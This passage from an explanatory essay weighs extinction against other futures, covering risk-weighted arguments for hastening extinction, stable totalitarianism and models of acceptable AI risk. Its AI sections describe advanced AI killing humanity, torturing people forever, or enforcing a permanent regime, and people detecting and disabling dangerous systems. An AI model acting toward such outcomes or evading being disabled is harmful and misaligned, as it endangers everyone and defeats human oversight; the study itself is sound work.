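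Thorstad answered that a credence of 1% in the hypothesis needs supporting arguments too. The version that produces these numbers combines several strong claims: existential risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of many thousands within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years. People can imagine countless other detailed stories about the far future, but at most a hundred incompatible stories can each have a probability of 1%.

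In the example, the safe future stops dominating the calculation when its probability falls below about one in 1.6 million. The hypothesis could be probably false and still be far more likely than that, so Chappell is right that doubts about it do not settle the question. But he does not show that its probability is above that level, and he accepts that people may treat it as negligible if they think the evidence warrants this. If they keep a minute credence and rely on an ever larger future to make up for it, their reasoning is again fanatical.

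We can estimate the credence by breaking the hypothesis into steps. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) lists 18 premises that might be needed for the view that AI is the main danger now and will later make humanity safe. They include claims about how hard it is to build a safe AI, whether such an AI could prevent all other catastrophes, and whether the future would be good. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all 18 are true is about 15%. At 80% each, it is about 1.8%, and at 70% it is about 0.16%.

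Bernard thinks it reasonable to give this version a low credence, perhaps below 1%. He does not treat the list as a proof, since some premises may be unnecessary and humanity could become safe in other ways. But even 0.16% is far above one in 1.6 million. Each of the 18 steps would need a probability below about 45% to bring the total under that level.

The hypothesis also has more support than an arbitrary story about the future, because most people want to survive and would try to reduce a danger they understood. This is a reason to expect the risk to fall somewhat, but it is a much stronger claim that the risk will fall from 20% to one in ten million and stay there for a billion years. How much of the future would be lost therefore depends mainly on the chance of lasting safety, about which people have very little evidence.

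### If only people now alive count

People who care only about those now alive can avoid most of this uncertainty. For them, if each of the eight billion people alive has about forty years left, extinction means the loss of 320 billion years of life. That loss is enormous, but it has an upper limit and hardly depends on what the background risk will be in a thousand years. This view also reverses Parfit's comparison, because a war that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone.

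Even so, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a thousand saves, on average, eight million people alive today. Weitzman took a figure of $10 million per life from Americans' choices about small risks. At that value, the 340 million people in the United States should be willing to pay up to $3.4 trillion for the reduction, counting only their own lives. In *X-risk agnosticism*, Chappell cites a similar argument by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman that reducing existential risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even without counting future generations.

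The bound matters when the reduction in risk is tiny or the sacrifice is very large. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a present life on average, which is worth about $80,000 at the American figure. If 10¹⁶ future lives also count, the same reduction saves 10,000 lives on average.

Those who count future lives may therefore ask much more of people alive today. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses Jeff McMahan's intuition that extinction is the worst outcome that is practically possible. Roberts worries that, if this is right, extinction would be worse than survival even in many cases where survival makes people's lives much worse.

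Suppose humanity could lower the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point if everyone gave up a year of life. Together, people would give up eight billion years. Counting only people now alive, the expected benefit is 1% of the 320 billion years they have left, or 3.2 billion years, so they should refuse. If we also count future people, and the population stays at eight billion, each century contains 800 billion years of life. Even if the background risk of extinction stays at 20% per century forever, surviving this century gives an expected five more centuries, or 4,000 billion years, and 1% of that is 40 billion years, so they should accept.

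## Permanent dictatorship: outcomes that may be worse than extinction

The calculations in favour of preventing extinction have so far been based on the assumption that humanity's future would be good on the whole. If it might be terrible instead, survival is also risky, and extinction may not be the worst outcome. Extinction may prevent a vast amount of happiness, but its outcome is known in one respect, because no one suffers afterwards. The suffering in a terrible future has no obvious limit, since a miserable world could always last longer or contain more people.

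In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) defined existential risk to include bad forms of survival. He sorted the catastrophes into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, people live on but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. In a *shriek*, they reach that stage, but only in a very narrow form that leaves out most of what would be desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

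A permanent world dictatorship could be a crunch or a shriek, depending on its technology. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be neither, because humanity could eventually recover. All four classes concern lost potential, so they do not distinguish an empty future from one full of suffering.

### A regime without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about lasting dictatorship in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. According to the chapter's abstract, over 100 million civilians died under totalitarian governments in the twentieth century. These governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary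 people into willing servants. A regime might therefore remain brutal even after it had nothing left to fear.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that past totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because a new leader relaxed the system, as Khrushchev did after Stalin. On Econlib (2005), he describes the second problem as a dilemma. To survive, a regime needs successors who believe in it. But if it has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Better surveillance and longer-lived dictators would also help a regime last.

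80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks the risk of a truly perpetual regime is much lower than 5%. Its later overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, points out that such a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, which it describes as unlikely.

The loss depends heavily on how long the regime lasts. If a year of dictatorship is as bad as a year of a good future is good, a thousand-year dictatorship within a billion good years removes only about two millionths of the future's value. But a regime that ends can still be an existential catastrophe. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Toby Ord judges such a regime by the state in which it would leave humanity. It would have been a dark age if the survivors still had all their chances of success, but an existential catastrophe if they were much more likely to die out or collapse than to flourish.

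### How likely must a good future be?

Let extinction score 0, a good future +100 and a lasting dictatorship −D. If humanity survives, it reaches the good future with probability q and the dictatorship otherwise. The expected value of survival is

100q − D(1 − q),

which is above 0 when

q > D / (100 + D).

The break-even formula also applies here, with survival as the risky step. If D is 100, preventing extinction is good only if q is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if D is 900 and to 99% if D is 9,900. Someone who thinks 100 and 900 equally likely should use the average, 500, which requires a q above 83%. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 5%, as Caplan suggests, and the future is otherwise good, preventing extinction is good as long as D is below 1,900.

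Schell and Weitzman used the possibility of an infinite or unlimited loss to argue for avoiding catastrophe. Here an unlimited loss counts against survival, because no q below 100% would be high enough.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example to show that there is no lower limit to how bad a future can be. In the example, the whole solar system is about to be filled with vast numbers of beings in agony. Someone can build a machine that will either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or make the hell ten times as large. It seems plausible that they should build it only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, which implies that the larger hell is ten times as bad as the original one. By contrast, making a wonderful society ten times as large does not seem to make it nearly ten times as good.

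If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be, a tiny chance of a terrible future could make survival bad on average. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a pleasant society in our own solar system is already close to the best possible future, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as that society is good. Survival would then be bad on average if the chance of such a universe were greater than one in 10²². *Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as a problem for theories that put an upper limit on value, not as a reason to want extinction. It is also another case of fanaticism, since an almost negligible probability determines the conclusion.

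### Surveillance and world government

Some ways of preventing extinction could make dictatorship more likely. Bostrom has discussed technologies so dangerous that one malicious person could use them to start a pandemic and kill billions. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilisation against many such dangers. He thinks this is a considerable reason to create both, and that the reason is stronger if such technologies are more likely, though he also discusses the disadvantages.

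Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for a world government and warns that "unification itself is the greater threat". 80,000 Hours expects some increase in global cooperation to be worth the risk, but is unsure how to weigh the two dangers.

Suppose that a good future has a value of 100, extinction 0 and permanent dictatorship −D, and that surveillance would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of dictatorship from 1% to 2%. The good future becomes nine percentage points more likely, an expected gain of 9. The extra chance of dictatorship is an expected loss of 0.01 × D, so surveillance is worthwhile if D is below 900. If surveillance raised the chance of dictatorship to 5% instead, D would have to be below 150. Public oversight could therefore be valuable even if it made surveillance slightly less effective. If surveillance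 with oversight lowered the chance of extinction by only eight points but raised the chance of dictatorship by only a tenth of a point, it would be worthwhile for any D below 7,900.

### Pettigrew's argument from caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to expected value that allows people to give worse outcomes more weight. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) illustrates it with a choice of career. Law school offers a 99% chance of a success worth 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of a success worth 10. Failure is worth 0. Music school has the higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. But a cautious person might square the chance of success before multiplying it by the value of success, which gives law school 0.98 and music school 0.1.

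Someone using this theory replaces p, the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, with R(p), a function that represents their attitude to risk. The outcome's weight is R(chance of doing at least this well) minus R(chance of doing better). If R(p) is p, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) is p^1.5, the person is moderately cautious and regards a 50% chance of 100 as equal to a guaranteed 35. In the dictatorship example, this person needs q to be above 63% instead of 50% when D is 100, and above 93% instead of 90% when D is 900.

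In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applied Buchak's theory to the value of humanity's future. He considered four possible futures and measured their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows each future's weight for someone whose R(p) is p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious person |
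|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

One charity would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and another would raise it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. In each case, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion to make up the difference. By expected value, the first charity does far more good, adding about a billion years of very happy life. But the cautious person gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Pettigrew concludes that this person should support the second charity.

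He then argues that the conclusion may apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, a climber is leading seven others up a mountain, all roped together, and has to decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five of the eight would go on, but three would rather turn back than risk serious injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice could harm other people, the preferences of the more cautious among them should count for more. Since most people dislike risk, anyone deciding about humanity's future should be cautious on their behalf.

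Pettigrew says he does not know what to make of the conclusion, and he hopes it will not lead readers to change where they give their money. Some will take it as a reason to reject the ethical theory behind it, which adds up pleasure and pain. He accepts that if art and science added enough value to the happy future, even a cautious person might prefer to prevent extinction. But if R(p) is p^1.6, making that future eight times as good would still not be enough.

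His result is the same whatever the chance of extinction, but it depends heavily on the happy future being very unlikely. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely, but it would have 21 times the *weight*, and the same cautious person should try to prevent extinction. If the ratio stays at a hundred to one and R(p) = p^1.5, the recommendation changes once the probability of the happy future is above about one in 10,000. Few people who work on existential risk would put the probability lower than that.

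### Preventing misery without extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that even a very cautious person has a better option than making extinction more likely. People can try to prevent permanent totalitarianism, war and other causes of a miserable future directly. For any given reduction in the chance of that future, it is better to raise the chance of a happy or mediocre future than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. The direct approach would also help people alive today.

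Even if such threats are hard to remove and could always return, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Realistic attempts would involve violence, and failed attempts could leave the survivors with a ruined climate or a world at war. An attempt could therefore increase the chance of the miserable future that the cautious person most wants to avoid.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject the lesson Pettigrew draws from the climbers. They suggest that the leader should turn back because people should not expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if we don't know how they feel about risk.

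Our choices also affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, which creates a further difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, a couple can live in a quiet suburb or a hectic city. In either place, their child has an equal chance of being very happy or very unhappy, but each outcome is slightly better in the suburb. A child raised in the suburb would be cautious, and one raised in the city would enjoy risk. If the couple judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they should choose the city, because a child who enjoys risk would value the gamble more. That seems absurd, since the city makes each possible life slightly worse without improving the chance of a happy one.

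### Can survivors change their minds?

People who are unsure whether the future will be good may still prefer survival, because extinction is irreversible and survivors can learn more before deciding whether to continue. This resembles the argument for preserving Hells Canyon until people know more about its value.

However, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future, who would most need the option, would probably lack the power or motivation to think carefully and act on their conclusions. A dictator could keep a miserable world going even if everyone else in it wanted it to end. Extinction and permanent dictatorship are both irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not favour one over the other.

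If q is 80% and D is 900, survival is worth 80 − 180 = −100. If the dictatorship's victims have some chance of ending it, and the outcome scores 0 when they do, survival is worthwhile if that chance is above about 56%. With a 5% chance, survival is worth −91. Option value is more convincing when people can prevent a dictatorship after they see it coming, or when the future goes badly because of a mistake they are free to correct.

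*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* finds the argument from option value weak but still favours reducing the risk of extinction.

Buchak's theory creates another problem for the argument, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show with an example of two planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 70% chance that civilisation becomes a utopia on both, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that it becomes a dystopia on both, worth −100 each. If R(p) is p², a civilisation on one planet is worth 49 − 51 = −2, so a cautious humanity would rather go extinct. If it waits before going extinct, it has a 50% chance of finding a way to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting should therefore be better, but it scores −15.5, while immediate extinction scores −2. This is because the new possibility that both planets end up empty reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the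 weight on the worst.

### If future happiness counts for less

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction is bad only for those alive when it happens. On some versions, the misery of people who would not otherwise have existed does not count either. Both the +100 and the −D then drop out of the sum, and survival is good if it is good for people now alive.

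Other versions treat a new happy life as neutral but a new miserable life as bad. If survival is worth 1 to people now alive and D is 900, the chance of dictatorship must then be below one in 900. On any of these views, people who will exist regardless of our choices have an interest in not living under a dictatorship. Preventing one can therefore matter even to someone who does not see the absence of future generations as a loss.

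Views that put suffering first go further. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp has suggested that no amount of pleasure may outweigh extreme pain, as BioEdge (2025) reports. If so, no value of q below 100% would make survival worthwhile, and even a generally happy future would be bad if it contained enough agony. But *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* notes that people who hold such views may still think it bad to lead others to try to cause extinction. It adds that extinction's effect on total suffering would also depend on whether alien civilisations exist.

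Someone who gives these views a high probability, but not certainty, might want humanity to survive so that later generations can decide whether the views are right. A writer quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* thinks this reasoning gives far too much weight to option value. Later generations might not share our values or might be indifferent to suffering.

### Bostrom's "OK outcome"

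Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, an "OK outcome" is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship is not OK, so survival alone does not satisfy the rule. But the rule treats extinction and dictatorship as equally bad. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of extinction and another a 9% chance of a dictatorship with D at 900, and the future is otherwise good. Maxipok favours the second, although its expected value is 91 − 81 = 10, compared with 90 for the first.

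Bostrom accepted that the idea of existential risk would be less useful if many plausible futures lay between the very good and the very bad. But he thought that extinction was close to all-or-nothing, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might eventually approach the best possible course. A small improvement today would then make little difference in the long run. People with limited information might do better to concentrate on preventing catastrophe than to try to fine-tune the future.

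*Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two ways in which an action can help. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. An action that changes P to P′ and K to K′ has a total effect of

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely and the second from making the surviving future better. If P is 80% and K is 50, raising P to 82% adds 1, while raising K to 55 adds 4. Maxipok favours raising P, which would be right only if nobody could change K much.

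Surviving civilisations may not all end up near the best possible future. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to change their mind. Different groups might divide up space and use their shares in very different ways, leaving the future as a whole half as good as it could have been. One defence of Maxipok is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make most futures nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether this is true, but argues that the share of resources put to the best use could still be anything from almost none to all.

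Another defence is that the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually fade. This would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that civilisation survives at all. But some changes might last. A dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have AI systems that could enforce the regime indefinitely. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

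It therefore recommends paying attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, whether or not it involves existential catastrophe. If the chance of existential catastrophe is 20%, making the surviving future 1% better is worth as much as lowering that chance to 19.2%.

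## Advanced AI: extinction at a fixed cost, and damage that grows with delay

Advanced artificial intelligence might make people far richer and healthier, but it might also cause human extinction. The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much risk of extinction those benefits would justify. He gives death a fixed value, so the size of the worst possible loss is known. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne assume that a failure does more damage the more powerful the system is, perhaps without limit. They conclude that work on AI safety may do harm by postponing the failure until systems are more powerful.

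### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives death a score of 0 and bases the value of life on the usual American figure of about $10 million. That implies about $250,000 for a year of life, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1, life today therefore scores 6.

Suppose AI would raise that score to U but has a probability d of killing everyone. Because death scores 0, the risk is worth taking if

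(1 − d) × U > 6,

which means that d must be below 1 − 6/U. This is the break-even formula with a benefit of U − 6 and a loss of 6.

With the loss fixed, the answer depends on how large U can get. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, and people who consume c times as much as today have a utility of 6 + ln c, which has no upper limit. If the coefficient is 2, their utility is 7 − 1/c, which always stays below 7.

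| Consumption compared with today | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 20 times | 33.3% | 13.7% |
| 1,000,000 times | 69.7% | 14.3% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14.3% |

With logarithmic utility, a twentyfold rise in consumption justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction, and unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certainty. Jones finds that last result unappealing. With risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of at most one in seven, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth.

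Poorer people have more to gain. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average scores 5 today and should accept a risk of up to 29% in exchange for unlimited consumption. For someone who consumes twice the average, the limit is about 7%.

### Jones's own figures

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Society should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, because a 1% chance of losing everyone then outweighs 10% growth. With logarithmic utility, society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold and the total extinction risk is about 33%. With risk aversion of 2, it stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society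 should not run the AI in either case.

The 33% is lower than the 40% that a 55-fold rise would justify as a single gamble, because the society stops at the best moment, when the last year of growth is only just worth its risk.

In Jones's second model, the risk occurs only once, at the start, and consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption is 7.1%, half of one in seven, because people who refuse the AI still become richer. If the AI only raises growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of pausing for safety research to Jones's work, and corrected calculations show that a pause is sometimes best.

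Longer lives make a much bigger difference than wealth. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%. In Jones's model, each future year counts for 2% less than the one before, partly because people may have died by then and partly because they care less about later years. All future years together are therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5%, which raises the total to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain would justify a risk of 25% even if consumption didn't rise.

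### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than people to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

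(1 − d) × 1,400 > 40,

so d can be as high as 97%. If the AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's figure is much higher than Jones's because Bostrom's simple model does not discount later years and assumes that AI divides the death rate by 35 instead of by two. Bostrom's more detailed models include a discount rate of 3% a year. Applying that rate to the simple model would lower its limit from 97% to 44%.

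Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year of life slightly less than the last, using a coefficient of 0.26. This coefficient applies to years of life, whereas Jones's coefficient of 2 applies to consumption. With Bostrom's coefficient, utility still has no upper bound, and the undiscounted limit falls only to about 93%. If Y years of life were instead worth Y/(Y + 40), so that no life could be worth more than 1, the limit would fall to 49%.

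People can also wait while researchers make AI safer, but some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which has no discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results.

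| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves too little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full use. He does not recommend this as policy, because a badly designed pause could, for example, drive the work into secret military programmes. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

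### Adding future generations

Bostrom counts only people now alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Including them could greatly lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. For example, if AI's only benefit were 1,360 extra years of life for each of eight billion people, the total gain would be about 10¹³ years. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives of a century each, the loss would be about 10¹⁸ years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about one in 92,000.

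But AI might benefit future generations too, for example by preventing other catastrophes. If humanity has an 80% chance of a long future without AI and a 90% chance after a successful launch, a launch risk of up to 11% is acceptable.

The best time to launch also changes for people who care only about humanity's long-term survival. For them, waiting is dangerous only because something else might cause extinction in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and a successful AI would remove the danger. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years for people who count only those now alive.

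In Jones's second model, the effect of a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, depends on whether AI extends lives. If it does not, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, even if AI makes consumption unlimited. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever. In his example, this makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 1/11, or about 91%.

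Jones adds a simpler case in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50%. Neither figure would hold if scarce resources limited the total population. They would also fail if doctors would eventually extend lives as much without AI, because AI would then only bring the treatments forward by decades or centuries, while extinction would also remove all the time after that.

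### What to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3% and Americans gave up nearly 4% of national output.

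How much to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk, as well as on the value of the lives at stake. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

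If a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million, the best amount to spend is 8.3% of output, so the size of the loss matters a great deal. But if the initial risk is 0.1%, it is best to spend nothing. Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

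These figures count only people now alive. If society also values one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, because counting all future generations this way could require extreme sacrifices today.

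### The doomed climber

In Jones's spending model, safety work can only lower the risk. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety work could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb. With the chalk she will get higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so giving it to her would be wrong.

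Their argument about AI has the same structure, with four premises:

1. A serious failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we do safety work than if we do not.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

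If all four premises are true, we should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and ask which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to all safety measures. For instance, sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later.

The third premise is false for at least one kind of safety measure, which is pausing or halting AI development. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that it overlooks such proposals. Stopping early would prevent the greater damage that more powerful systems could do, just as a climber who comes down after four feet will not fall from forty. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies their argument might support. So the argument applies mainly to safety work that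 allows developers to keep building more powerful systems.

### If the fall is avoidable

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose an early failure would do damage of 10, and safety work either prevents failure altogether, with probability q, or postpones it until the damage is 100. Looking only at damage, the work is worthwhile if

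(1 − q) × 100 < 10,

so q must be above 90%. If the later damage is 1,000, q must be above 99%. If there is no limit to how much damage a later failure could do, safety work would have to be almost perfect.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can be. Safety depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. It also requires precision, which gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. AI could help with safety, but even a brief period in which safety measures fell behind the danger might be enough for disaster.

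The calculation leaves out what people gain if no failure happens. If success would be worth 200, safety work is worthwhile when

q × 200 − (1 − q) × 100 > −10,

which needs a q of only 30%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such benefits are very speculative, since a system able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That is a reason to be unsure about the 200, but it does not justify setting it to zero.

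Certain failure is a strong claim, and two of the three philosophers do not claim elsewhere that extinction is certain. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways in which humanity might survive. Researchers may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, humanity may ban it, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, humanity would have a 76% chance of survival. Replying to critics, the three add that their objections do not prove that attempts to give AI safe goals will fail. An accident that kills 10,000 people may be close to certain in the long run, but this doesn't make extinction certain.

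### If the damage has a ceiling

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the climbing example is not quite realistic, because above a certain height every fall is fatal. They say that if damage from AI also has a maximum, the argument applies only until a failure might cause that much damage. Once a failure would kill everyone, delaying it adds no deaths and gives everyone extra years of life.

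A ceiling on damage also affects their argument about mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. They worry that mitigation could make the date of failure less predictable, and that the extra harm from very late failures would outweigh the harm avoided by early ones. Suppose a failure in year t does damage of t². A failure in year 10 does damage of 100, while one that is equally likely in year 5 or year 15 averages (25 + 225)/2 = 125. But if damage cannot exceed 50, the failure in year 10 does damage of 50 and the less predictable one averages (25 + 50)/2 = 37.5, so the less predictable failure is better.

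They doubt that the damage from AI has a ceiling, because a hostile system might keep people alive and torture them forever. The same possibility would undermine Jones's assumption that the worst score is 0. If a failed AI leaves people with a score of −D, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption, with risk aversion of 2, falls from 1/7 to 1/(7 + D), which is 1% when D is 93. However, if most failures that could cause extinction would simply kill everyone, the damage is usually close to its ceiling, and the argument against postponing those failures is correspondingly weak.

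### What happens after the first failure

The second premise concerns only the first failure, but the total damage matters more. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that we should save it, but reply that AI may differ, because a small disaster could lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe could attract more money and bring the final disaster sooner.

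An early failure therefore helps only if people respond to it. Suppose failures in three successive years would do damage of 1, 10 and 100. Without safety work, the total is 111 if development continues regardless, but 1 if the first accident leads to a permanent ban. Safety work that prevents the first two failures makes the total 100 in either case. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend using accidents to win support for a ban, but say this does not justify causing accidents or allowing them to happen.

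Even when a later failure is worse, the years before it may make up for the added harm. Suppose an early failure would kill relatively few people and end AI development, leaving everyone else with 40 ordinary years of life. With safety work, AI would instead improve people's lives for 20 years and then kill everyone. For people now alive, the two outcomes are about equally good if those 20 years are twice as good as ordinary ones. If future generations also count, 20 good years could hardly make up for the loss of those generations.

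The extra time might also change the outcome. Researchers could discover that a planned system is too dangerous, and governments could still decide to stop, so postponing the failure has option value. People building AI may still be able to turn back, unlike a climber who cannot come down.
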